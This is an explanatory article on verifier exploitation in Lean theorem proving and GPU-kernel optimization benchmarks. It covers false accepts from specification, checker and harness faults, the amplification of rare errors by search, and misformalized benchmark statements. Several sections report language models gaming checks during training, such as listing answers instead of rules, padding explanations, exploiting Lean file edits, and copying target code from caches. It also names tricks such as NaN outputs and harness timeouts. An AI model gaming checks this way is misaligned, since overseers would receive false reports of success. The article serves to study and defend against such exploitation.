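# Verifier exploitation in formal proving and automated code optimization

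## What an exact check is and where it can fail

Programs now check much of what AI systems produce before any person looks at it. In mathematics and programming, these checks have a reputation for being exact. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle that checks every step. Programmers optimizing code can run the old and new versions, compare the results and time both. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a paper on training language models with automatic checks, states the common view in its opening lines: "In mathematics and code the verifier is exact."

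An exact check applies a fixed rule that returns yes or no, without relying on a grader's opinion. The rule can still accept results that aren't what people wanted. Search and training have produced formal theorems that pass the check but settle nothing, and supposedly faster programs that skip the work. This is called verifier exploitation. Two small examples show how the checks work and where they fail.

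### From source text to kernel

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant in one. Leo de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a lecture on the system whose chief architect he is, defined what it means for a number to be odd and then proved that 3 is odd. With a name added to the theorem, the two lines are:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem three_odd : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
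```

The first line defines a natural number n as odd if there is some k with n = 2k + 1. In the second line, `odd 3` is the statement and everything after `:=` is the proof. The proof supplies a witness, k = 1, and uses an instruction called `decide` to check the remaining fact, 3 = 2 · 1 + 1.

According to the Lean reference manual, a parser then turns the characters into a syntax tree, and macro expansion replaces abbreviations with more basic syntax. Next, the elaborator translates the result into Lean's core language, which is far smaller than the language people write in. It fills in whatever the author left implicit: that 3 is a natural number, which kind of addition the plus sign denotes, and what the angle brackets build. It also runs `decide`, a tactic, or small program, that constructs a piece of a proof. Here, `decide` looks up a procedure for settling equations between numbers,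 runs it, and returns a proof if the result is true. The elaborator's final output is a proof term, a single expression in the core language with every step spelled out.

The kernel, the small program that checks every finished proof, runs only at this point. It works out what the proof term proves and compares that with the statement the user wrote, unfolding definitions and doing arithmetic where necessary. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, calls this comparison the step that decides whether a proof is correct. For `three_odd`, the kernel unfolds `odd 3`, substitutes 1 for k, and gets 3 on both sides.

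With 2 as the witness, the proof fails because 2 · 2 + 1 is 5. `decide` reports an error before the proof reaches the kernel. If a faulty tactic had produced a term anyway, the kernel would have made the comparison and rejected it. Tactics can therefore be complicated or buggy without causing an invalid proof to be accepted. This design is called the de Bruijn criterion, which allows the search for a proof to use any method, provided that a small program checks the result.

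According to the Lean manual, a build without errors or warnings, or a blue double tick in the editor, means that the elaborator could interpret the theorem's statement and that the kernel accepted a proof of it from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. A theorem still gets the double tick if it uses an imported lemma that contains `sorry`, a keyword that stands in for a missing proof.

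The second message closes that gap. Lean converts every `sorry` into an axiom, and the command `#print axioms three_odd` lists all the axioms on which the theorem rests, directly or through other theorems. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: from the fact that a collection is not empty, one may pick an element of it.
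- `Quot.sound`: if a relation holds between two things, they become equal once one divides the collection by that relation.

A proof may use anywhere from none to all three, so "depends only on the three standard axioms" means that the listing shows no unfinished steps and no extra declared assumptions.

### Running two programs side by side

The other kind of check concerns GPU kernels, which are programs that run on a graphics processor and are unrelated to proof kernels. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives language models 250 kernel-writing tasks. In each task, the model receives a working reference program in PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, and has to write a faster replacement that computes the same thing.

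The project's web page, Stanford's *KernelBench*, has vector addition as its simplest illustration. The reference program takes two rows of 128 numbers and returns `a + b`. The replacement gives each pair of numbers to its own thread on the graphics processor. A script then draws random values for a and b, runs both programs and compares the outputs, five times over. Computers round when they calculate with decimals, so two correct programs can differ in the last digits, and the comparison has to allow for this. The page sets both the absolute and the relative tolerance at 0.01. Under PyTorch's usual comparison function, a new value y′ passes against the old value y if

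|y′ − y| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 · |y|.

If all five comparisons succeed, the replacement counts as correct. The script runs each program three times to warm up and then 100 times to measure its mean time. The speedup is the old program's mean time divided by the new one's, so going from 2 milliseconds to 1 is a speedup of 2. The benchmark's score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the replacement is correct and its speedup exceeds a threshold p.

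No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike, since it would also solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. Random testing is the usual substitute, and Ouyang and colleagues argue that it suits GPU kernels because they are mostly arithmetic with little branching. They tested 100 machine-written GPU kernels on 5 inputs and on a larger set of 100. Of these kernels, 50 passed on every input in both sets, 19 ran but returned wrong values on every input in both sets, and the other 31 crashed, did not compile or returned an output of the wrong shape. This is decent evidence that five inputs catch the ordinary mistakes of language models, but it is no evidence about programs selected for passing the test. Five inputs is also more than the norm if *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* is right that the standard industry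 check is one comparison at a single shape, data type and random seed.

"Exact" covers two rather different kinds of check. If a proof assistant's kernel accepts a theorem about all odd numbers, the theorem holds for all of them, whereas a GPU kernel that passes its test has only matched the reference on five inputs of one size.

### Specification, checker, harness

In both examples, the verifier is the whole system that decides whether an output counts as a success, and it has three parts. A fault in any one of them can cause a false accept, in which the verifier passes an output that does not do what its users wanted.

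The specification is the formal statement of what is wanted. In Lean it is `odd 3` together with the definition of `odd`. For vector addition, the unwritten specification is that the program must match the reference program's behaviour on rows of 128 numbers, to within the tolerance, and run faster.

Suppose someone wants to prove that no odd number is perfect, which is an open problem. (A perfect number, such as 6, equals the sum of its smaller divisors.) To exclude trivial cases, she means to add the condition 1 < n but types n < 1. The only natural number below 1 is 0, which is not odd, so no number meets both conditions and the theorem is vacuously true, with a two-line proof. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, and the list of axioms shows nothing wrong. A 2022 post in the Lean community's chat archive gives a simpler example, a lemma that proves 3 = 4 by assuming 1 = 2. Lean reports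 no axioms for it because a hypothesis is not an axiom. A better kernel would not catch such problems, so someone has to read the statement.

The checker decides whether an output meets the specification. For the theorem it is the Lean kernel, and for the GPU kernel it is the comparison of outputs. Suppose a programmer writes that comparison by hand as "reject if the difference is greater than 0.01". Floating-point arithmetic has a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as zero divided by zero, and any greater-than test involving NaN is false. A program that only fills its output with NaN therefore passes, and it runs very fast. PyTorch's own comparison function treats NaN as a mismatch by default, so this fault requires a hand-written check. The equivalent in a proof assistant is a soundness bug, which lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, and any other statement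 can then be proved from that one.

The harness is the code that runs the checker, times it, reads its result and reports a score. In the GPU example, it is the script with the random inputs and the clock. For a theorem, it might be a program that pastes a submitted proof into a file, starts Lean and reads the messages. Suppose this program gives Lean 60 seconds and records a success if the word "error" does not appear in the output. If a submission sends a tactic into an endless loop, the harness will kill the process when time runs out, and Lean will return no messages. The harness will then record a success although the kernel never accepted a proof. This can happen even when the theorem is stated correctly.

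Real harnesses have had equally simple faults. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) mentions checks that accept a program's printed output as evidence of correctness. Stanford's *KernelBench v0.1* lists GPU kernels that computed nothing but passed because the script read their output from memory that still held the reference answer.

The trusted computing base is all the software and hardware that must work correctly for a check's result to be trustworthy. *Type Checking in Lean 4* reproduces a list for Lean by Mario Carneiro, who has described Lean's logic in detail. The list includes the soundness of the logic, the elaborator's translation of what the user typed, and the underlying processor, firmware and operating system. Anyone who compiles and runs a verified program also has to trust the compilers.

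The kernel is small, but an ordinary build has a large trusted computing base. Bernstein (2023), in *Verifying leangoppa*, warned users of his Lean proofs that Lean is a general-purpose programming language and that malicious code anywhere in Lean or in the project can compromise the verification. Two months later Limperg (2023), in *PSA about trusting Lean proofs*, posted a few lines of code that entered a bogus theorem in Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. The strictest procedure in the Lean manual rechecks an exported proof away from the submitted code. According to the manual, this procedure still relies on five assumptions, including that no single bug affects every checker in use and that the statement itself is correct.

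The trusted computing base for a GPU kernel test includes PyTorch, the compiler, the graphics driver, the clock, and the reference program, with no small core to rely on instead. The replacement kernel must also reproduce any bugs in the reference program.

### What counts as exploitation

Faults like these matter more when an automatic process is searching for outputs that pass. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores each one, and training adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the score comes from an automatic check, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Evolutionary search works on the outputs and can leave the model unchanged. It keeps a pool of candidate programs, makes altered copies (now often by having a language model rewrite them), scores the copies and carries the best ones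 forward. Both processes select for whatever the verifier accepts, including outputs that pass only because of a fault in the check.

Verifier exploitation means getting an output accepted through a fault in the verifier rather than by doing the task, whether or not this is intentional. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) also defines a hack by its outcome, as any answer that the verifier accepts (R = 1) but that is incorrect (c = 0). Training raises the total probability of acceptance, which is the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of a hack, and both receive the same reward.

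An honest mistake can also satisfy that formula, so the narrower term needs care. For example, a GPU kernel that adds numbers in blocks of four might omit the remainder when the length is not a multiple of four. It passes a test on 128 numbers because it adds them correctly, whereas the NaN program passes for a reason unrelated to addition. The distinction can become unclear if dropping the remainder also saves time, because a search for speed will then favour the mistake, and it hardly matters that it first arose by accident.

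Overfitting is a separate problem. A model tuned on a limited sample picks up accidents of that sample and does worse on fresh cases from the same source. Fresh cases therefore expose overfitting, but they do not expose the NaN program, which passes on any number of new inputs. A program that stores the answers to five known test inputs fails on fresh inputs, as an overfitted model would, but it is exploitation because it does no adding and passes only because the harness reuses its inputs.

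A search can exploit a verifier without deliberate deception, which requires someone to know that an output is bad and present it as good. For example, a search that alters programs at random can reach the NaN program through a stray division by zero. The Lean manual sorts proof attempts into honest and malicious ones, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is sensible advice about how much checking to do, but an accepted proof is not enough to establish what the model intended.

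Verifier exploitation overlaps with several related terms. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as two names for finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, often by optimizing the objective exactly as its designers wrote it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for training and "specification gaming" for models in use. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) separates tampering with the tests from satisfying a check that defines correctness too loosely, which is roughly the difference between a fault in the harness and a fault in the specification or checker.

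The verifier's own records are not enough to show whether exploitation has taken place. Moya and colleagues prove this for their setting. If the verifier is the only source of feedback, the complete training record has the same probability distribution whether every accepted answer is correct or some are hacks, so no monitor that reads only that record can distinguish the two cases. Detecting exploitation requires a second source of information about correctness, such as a person who reads the theorem statement or a test that the harness does not contain.

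## What search does to a rare checking error

People who trust an exact check usually have something like this argument in mind, even if they never write it down:

- The specification matches what people want.
- The checker accepts only outputs that meet the specification.
- The harness reports what the checker found.
- More search does not weaken any of the claims above.

If all of this holds, anyone can trust an accepted output, whatever process produced it. Even if a search submits millions of bad programs, the check will reject them all.

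A single case is enough to damage the claims about the specification, the checker and the harness. For the specification, it would be an accepted theorem that doesn't mean what was intended. For the checker, it would be an accepted proof of a false statement, which a kernel soundness bug makes possible. For the harness, it would be a recorded success without a successful check, the kind of fault behind speedups that the makers of the AI CUDA Engineer retracted in 2025. Testing the claim about search instead requires keeping the verifier fixed, searching harder, and comparing whether false accepts make up a larger share of accepted results.

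In practice the specification, checker and harness always have small errors, so it matters a great deal whether search amplifies them.

### Rare errors and hard tasks

Suppose a search makes many attempts at a task. A share p of them are correct, and the verifier accepts all of these. Of the wrong attempts, it accepts a share e, the false-accept rate. The false share of accepted outputs is then

(1 − p)e / (p + (1 − p)e).

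With p = e = 0.001, a million attempts give 1,000 correct answers and 999 false accepts. The verifier has rejected 99.9% of the wrong answers, and about half of what it accepted is still wrong. Doctors know the same problem from screening for rare diseases. If e stays at 0.001 and the task gets harder, the false share climbs quickly:

| Share of attempts that are correct | False share of accepted outputs |
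|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| none | 100% |

A verifier's record on easy tasks is a poor guide to its output on hard ones. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested the verifier for *Gaia2*, their benchmark of errands on a simulated phone, on 450 hand-labelled runs. Its precision was 0.99, meaning 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. Taken with their other figures, this implies that about a third of the sample was correct and that the verifier accepted one or two of the 300 or so wrong runs. On tasks where an agent succeeds once in 100 tries, though, accepting wrong runs at the same rate would produce roughly one false accept for every two correct runs.

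When a search keeps going until something passes, the chance of a false accept grows with the number of wrong attempts. If the checker accepts a wrong attempt with probability e = 0.0001, the chance of at least one false accept in n independent wrong attempts is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which is about 10% for 1,000 attempts, 63% for 10,000 and over 99.99% for 100,000. Impossible tasks are the worst case, since no real solution can end the search early. They are easy to create by accident, for example through a typo that makes a theorem statement false.

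The measured share of false passes in code training is substantial. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) covers 873 attempts from the data used to train a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the proper fix on a case described in the bug report. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports how often models in a single training run found copies of the target code in build folders and package caches while working on a set of programming tasks. This happened in 12.33% of all attempts, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward.

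### Why training is worse than repeated tries

The 63% figure assumes that every try is an independent draw with the same e. Training breaks both assumptions, since each round makes answers like the accepted ones more likely, including wrong answers that were accepted. The false-accept rate e depends on which wrong answers the model produces as well as on the verifier, so it can rise a lot even if the verifier stays the same. If one wrong answer in 1,000 uses a trick that fools the verifier, e is 0.001, and it reaches 1 once every wrong answer uses the trick.

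Tricks also tend to transfer between tasks better than solutions do, because a proof of one theorem may not help much with the next, while a trick that fools the checker may earn reward on every theorem.

Moya and colleagues worked out when the false share grows, for an idealized training process without sampling noise. Let A be the share of attempts that the verifier accepts and q the false share among those, so that correct answers make up A(1 − q) of all attempts. If A goes from 10% to 30% while q goes from 20% to 80%, the reward triples and correct answers fall from 8% of attempts to 6%. Their condition for q to grow is

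(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions in which changing the model's parameters most increases the probability of correct answers, false accepts and rejected answers. The term containing q is never negative and grows with q, so it increases the false share more when false accepts are already common. The other term is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour false accepts even more. It can also be negative enough to shrink the false share. Whether the false share grows therefore depends on the model and the task.

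### Random and systematic errors

Whether an error can grow in this way depends on its type. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, as when a verifier flips its result with a fixed probability. A systematic error depends on the question and the answer themselves, as when a verifier accepts anything that contains a particular word.

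Random errors are fairly harmless in theory. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled training with a verifier that accepts correct answers at one rate and wrong answers at another. As long as J, the first rate minus the second, is above zero, training drives out the wrong answers, and the noise only slows it down. Every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted, so there is nothing to exploit. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar results on programming tasks. With 5% of correct answers wrongly rejected, raising the false-accept rate from 5% to 50% lowered the best test score only from 0.892 to 0.878, though each setting had just one random seed.

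Averages like these hide systematic errors. A verifier can accept only one wrong answer in 1,000 overall and still accept one particular trick every time. J is zero between that trick and a correct answer. Most exact checkers return the same result every time they run on the same input, so nearly all their errors are systematic. The NaN comparison in the GPU example lets NaN through every time. Timing noise in speed tests is the main exception.

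Egashira and colleagues compared the two types by planting errors in an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained two small language models on decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for 500 steps with 256 answers per step, then tested them on 500 new questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| What the training verifier accepted | OLMo3-7B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
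| (before training) | 16.2 | 20.6 |
| Correct answers only | 93.5 | 85.6 |
| Also half of all wrong answers, at random | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| Also wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 54.3 | 69.2 |
| Also any answer containing "Certainly" | 54.3 | 64.3 |
| Also any answer containing "python" | 2.0 | 0.6 |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered scores by a few points. Accepting near misses lowered them much more, because the false-accept rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so the models had nothing left to learn from. Under the "python" rule, the models lost the skill entirely. They began to write Python-like code with an invented output underneath, and training rewarded them for it.

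The size of the error at the start of training poorly predicted the damage. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers than before, but the final results were worse. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) similarly concludes that when the verifier is itself a language model, its accuracy on a fixed set of answers does not show how well it resists reward hacking.

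The planted errors were artificial, and the most harmful ones rewarded things the models already did fairly often. A real bug in a proof checker might be much harder to trigger.

### Models that found the loophole themselves

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes a more natural loophole. The task gives a model descriptions of trains, says which ones go east, and asks for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A loose check tests only whether the rule labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a general rule. The researchers caught this by renaming the trains and checking the same answer again, since only a real rule would still pass.

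The experiment covered 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty. Across all models, there were 40 shortcuts in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, shows the effect of difficulty most clearly. In the easiest quarter it solved 99% of tasks and took no shortcuts. In the hardest quarter it solved 3% and took shortcuts on 184 of 250, so about 96% of the answers that passed the loose check were false. This one model produced about three quarters of all the shortcuts, so the trend depends heavily on it. Shortcuts also increased with reasoning effort. GPT-5 mini took 0 at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

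Models that had not gone through training with verifiable rewards took no shortcuts. This comparison is weak evidence because OpenAI's training methods are presumed, and two of the three Olmo models known to have had this kind of training took none either. Better evidence comes from two runs that started from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, one rewarded with the loose check and the other with the check that renames trains. With the loose check, the two scores rose together until about step 250 and then split, reaching a gap of about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale by step 500. With the stricter check, the gap stayed small. These runs test the claim about search more directly because the loose check did not change during training, but they are only one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle.

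*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses a task in which the true score is available for every answer. A model has to explain a security policy's decision to allow or block a request by citing the features that caused it, such as the user's role or the tool involved. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out the real reasons for each decision. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the true score and on seven degraded versions of it, for 150 steps each.

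One degraded score rewarded any set of features sufficient to determine the decision, with no penalty for irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its answers, and by the end of training it cited seven to nine of the ten features. In one example it cited eight when three mattered. On 96 held-out cases, the degraded score finished at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871, averaged over two runs.

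Random noise also did harm here, which complicates the reassuring theory. When the verifier had a 15% chance of misreading each feature, the true score ended at 0.678. But that noise corrupted about 80% of the scores, and the verifier's own score fell below the true one, so a developer would have seen a disappointing number. With padding, the developer would have seen near-perfect results.

The harm from padding was also positive in all ten further runs with other software and settings, and it was more than two standard errors from zero in seven of them. It was smaller than in the original setup, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 against 0.218, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

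Both experiments use small models and tasks built for research. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports the same pattern during the training of a 560-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs. The reward required that the file pass Lean's check and that the target theorem's statement stay unchanged, but the model could edit everything around the theorem. At about step 80 the pass rate rose sharply. The developers found the cause, added a program that inspects each file for cheating, and resumed training from step 80. They then compared the two versions on 1,024 training problems. Of the exploiting model's proofs, 999 passed the old check and only 286 passed the new one, so 71% of the proofs that the old check accepted were false. The repaired model had fewer proofs that passed the old check (702) but far more that passed the new one (499).

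### Exploits that the search never reaches

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) concludes from cases of this type that "RL-trained provers will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward." Its evidence there is at least three accepted proofs from one family of models, all relying on the same Lean bug. These proofs show that models can find a loophole, which is a much weaker claim than that they will find and exploit any loophole that increases reward.

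In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a thread on the Lean community's chat, GasStationManager (2025) argued that with enough exploration models will find whatever flaw a proof checker has. Jason Rute replied that people can make the attack surface very small by relying on a little heavily inspected code, backed up by other checkers. He thought an exploit would then have to be truly ingenious. Arithmetic can support his view. If an exploit turns up once in a trillion independent attempts, a search of a billion attempts has about a one in a thousand chance of finding it. Training doesn't help until the exploit is found, because it can only reinforce answers that the model has actually produced. Rad and colleagues prove this for their model, in which behaviour that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

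Some of Egashira and colleagues' own runs support this. When they repeated the "python" experiment with a model that had already been trained to follow instructions, it never wrote the word, and training went as well as it did with a perfect verifier. They also tried rewarding short phrases. The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" both tended to appear in slightly worse answers than average. Rewarding "reason step by", which started out in 12.8% of answers, wrecked the model. "Let me verify" started out in 5.9% and disappeared, leaving the model about as accurate as normal training would have. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models stopped exploiting the rule.

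I would put the main weakness of the reply in the word "independent".

A model that has read Lean's source code and public bug reports does not search at random, so its odds of finding a flaw may be far better than one in a trillion. A model's ability can also matter in other ways. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the padding loophole barely harmed one model (0.017) until the researchers gave the model a better start, when the harm rose to 0.087.

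The reply also holds only if the exploit is rarer than the solution, not just rare in absolute terms. A false-accept rate of one in a billion hardly matters for a routine lemma that a model proves one time in ten. But the chance of finding a real proof of a famous open problem might also be one in a billion, in which case an accepted proof is as likely to be false as true.

Nobody knows the false-accept rate of a good proof checker, and measuring it is hard. GasStationManager suggested planting canaries, theorem statements known to be false, among the training problems, so that any accepted proof of one exposes a fault. However, Rute pointed out that a model may not seriously try to prove something blatantly false, and GasStationManager worried that discarding models that get caught might leave behind those that avoid the canaries. If 10,000 independent attempts on false statements all fail,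 the 95% confidence upper bound on the false-accept rate is about 3 in 10,000. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million failed attempts, and the bound would hold only for the kinds of attempts the model was making at the time.

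## Misformalized theorem statements in prover benchmarks

The theorem about odd perfect numbers with the mistyped condition is a misformalization, a formal statement whose meaning differs from that of the intended informal statement. Misformalizations are easiest to study in benchmarks for AI provers. These benchmarks are collections of theorem statements that each end in `sorry`, and a prover's score is the share for which it finds a proof the kernel accepts. Developers often train on similar statements, so a misformalized one can distort the model as well as its score.

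### Three valid proofs of wrong theorems

Lean accepts the proof of each theorem below, and each theorem makes a claim that a mathematician would reject.

```
theorem sub_wrong : ∃ n : ℕ, n - 5 = 0 ∧ n ≠ 5 := ⟨3, by decide⟩
theorem div_wrong : ∃ x : ℚ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
theorem hyp_wrong (x : ℕ) (h : x + 3 = 1) : x = 100 := by omega
```

`sub_wrong` states that some natural number other than 5 leaves 0 when you subtract 5 from it. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (ℕ, or 0, 1, 2 and so on) returns 0 when the result would be negative, so 3 − 5 = 0 and 3 is a valid witness. The same convention can also make a true exercise false. For example, "if n − 5 = 0, then n = 5" fails in ℕ because n could be 3. Stating both theorems over the integers fixes the problem.

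`div_wrong` claims that some rational number has a reciprocal of 0. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input, and Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, sets any division by zero equal to 0, so 1/0 = 0. This causes no contradiction, because Mathlib's rule that x · (1/x) = 1 requires x ≠ 0. But an author who forgets the convention can write a wrong statement, such as "x / x = 1 for every x", which is unprovable because 0 / 0 = 0.

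In `hyp_wrong`, the author wanted the solution of x + 3 = 1, which is −2, but declared x to be a natural number. Then x + 3 is at least 3, so the hypothesis `h` can never hold and the theorem is vacuously true. `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, proves that x = 100 and would prove x = 7 the same way.

All three faults occur in published benchmarks. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* lists several problems in FormalMath and ProverBench in which natural-number subtraction changed the meaning. One problem in CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, concerned the smallest period N of a sequence, and an early version assumed that no number below N was a period. But 0 is a period of every sequence, because shifting by zero places changes nothing. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and the theorem had a short proof by contradiction.

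### Where the mistakes come from

The fullest classification comes from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind project to collect research-level mathematics in Lean. The collection has 7,559 statements, 1,642 of them open problems. The project has fixed 291 misformalizations and sorts them into levels by how much the formalizer is at fault. At the translation level, the informal text is accurate and explicit, but the Lean version is wrong. Where the source is underspecified, the informal text is accurate but leaves out details. At the source level, the informal text is not what its author intended.

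| Level | Type | What goes wrong | Number fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean parses the notation differently from what the author expected, for example because of a misplaced bracket | 9 (3%) |
| Translation | Semantic | The author misses how Lean represents numbers or operations | 103 (35%) |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The author uses a wrong quantifier or connective, or drops a hypothesis | 140 (48%) |
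| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | The source relies on a condition that experts take for granted | 23 (8%) |
| Source | Reporting | The statement changed as people repeated it, often through a typo | 15 (5%) |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contains a genuine error | 1 (0.3%) |

The three translation types make up 252 of the 291 cases, or 87%. In principle, a careful reader comparing the two texts side by side could catch them all. The source-level share is probably underestimated, because noticing such an error requires knowing the mathematics well enough to doubt the source.

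A semantic error can be hard to see even for someone who knows Lean. One definition in the collection was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, so it required every coefficient to be odd. But in Lean a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of the variable, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial satisfied the definition, so any theorem with this hypothesis was vacuously true.

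A formal statement can also be wrong because it omits a convention that mathematicians leave unstated. Problem 58 on the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems concerns two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. The question is whether some sum of a member of one and a member of the other must be composite. Green meant large N, as any number theorist would assume, but the first Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. With N = 1, both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime. This one-line counterexample settles the formal question but doesn't answer Green's.

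### Using provers to find bad statements

The project uses this weakness to test its statements. People who know both Lean and the subject review each contributed statement, and language models compare it against the source. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, also runs on new submissions. After a statement enters the collection, provers periodically try both to prove and to disprove it. A person reads every proof or disproof of an open problem. If it settles the intended question, the maintainers reclassify the problem as solved. If it relies on a defect in the statement, they correct the statement, and provers try the new version in the next round. *Formal Conjectures* reports that these inspections mostly find misformalizations.

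Such a search will readily find statements that are easier than they should be, or false for a trivial reason. It misses defects that leave the problem as hard as before, and easier versions that are still too hard for current provers. The project therefore includes 2,144 simple test theorems about its definitions. A failed test can expose a bad definition before anyone attempts the main problem. Some corrections are also made to the informal source. For example, attempts to formalize Erdős Problem 978 led to a longer informal statement with several extra conditions.

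Expert review alone leaves many errors. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 *Annals* papers. They worked for ten months and reviewed each statement in depth. Then they repeatedly audited the statements with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, telling the models to test special cases and look for unexpectedly easy proofs or disproofs. The audits exposed formalization mistakes in 11 of the 50, which the team fixed before release. For 7 others, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption and was false as printed. One of these bounds a probability by an expression with the factor log ℓ, which is 0 when ℓ = 1, even though the probability is positive. Any specialist would assume ℓ ≥ 2 without being told.

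Browning and colleagues also counted 511 merged misformalization fixes in the Google DeepMind collection by 2 October 2026, against 3,604 statements, or about one fix for every seven statements. The project's own total is 291. The two counts presumably follow different rules, so neither gives a reliable error rate.

### miniF2F and its corrected versions

Most published comparisons of provers have used miniF2F, a set of 488 problems split equally into test and validation sets. The problems come from textbooks and school competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked every problem, found that the English and Lean versions disagreed in over half of them, and corrected more than 300 of the Lean statements.

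Some of the English problem statements lacked necessary information, did not say what kind of number a variable was, or gave a wrong answer. Others asked for an answer that the Lean version already stated. Many of the Lean statements were simpler than the English because they dropped part of the question or added helpful assumptions. Sixteen Lean statements were unprovable, 13 of them in the test set.

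One unprovable problem is to show that if r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3, then r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. This is true with the school definition of a cube root. But Mathlib defines powers of negative numbers through complex numbers, so for negative r, r^(1/3) is half the ordinary cube root of |r|. When r ≈ −143.6, r^(1/3) is about 5.236/2 = 2.618, and 2.618 + 1/2.618 ≈ 3. The hypothesis holds, but r³ + 1/r³ is negative.

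Ospanov and colleagues released two corrected versions. For version 2s ("simplified") they corrected the English statements and then made the Lean statements match, leaving the answers in both. For version 2c ("competition") they restored the original wording of the problems from the IMO and the American Mathematics Competitions. Version 2c leaves out any answer that the contest didn't supply. They then gave five provers 32 attempts per problem. The table shows the percentage of the 244 test problems each prover solved.

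| Prover | Original | 2s | 2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0 | 41.0 | 38.1 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2 | 48.4 | 46.3 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4 | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| Goedel-V2 | 82.0 | 74.2 | 72.5 |

Every prover did worse on the corrected versions, by 5 to 10 points on 2s and 8 to 12 on 2c. The cause is fairly clear for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. It lost 17 of the 85 problems that Ospanov and colleagues had marked as simplified and gained 5 of the 13 that were formerly unprovable, which accounts for 12 of its net loss of 13. Goedel-V2 had a net loss of 19, but the same two groups account for only 2. The rest may come from other edits or from variation between runs.

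Some of the new difficulty is also debatable. One problem asks for the positive solution of an equation with three fractions. The original Lean statement assumed that the denominators were not zero, and version 2 drops these assumptions because the English statement doesn't mention them. A contestant would take them for granted, since the equation is meaningless otherwise. But in Lean a fraction with a zero denominator equals 0, so the prover must now rule out three extra cases. Another problem asks for the distance between the two points where a parabola meets a line. The original used plain coordinates, and version 2 uses sets of points in a formal Euclidean plane. Part of a prover's drop in score on such problems reflects how well it handles Mathlib's geometry.

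Version 2c has a gap of its own. IMO 1997 Problem 5 asks for all pairs of positive integers with x^(y²) = y^x. The original Lean statement listed the three answers. In version 2c, the prover must define the solution set itself and then prove that a pair satisfies the equation exactly when it belongs to the set. A prover could define the set as "all pairs that satisfy the equation", which would make the theorem trivial, and the kernel would accept the proof. Someone still has to judge whether an answer is mathematically meaningful, as *Formal Conjectures* acknowledges for its own answer slots.

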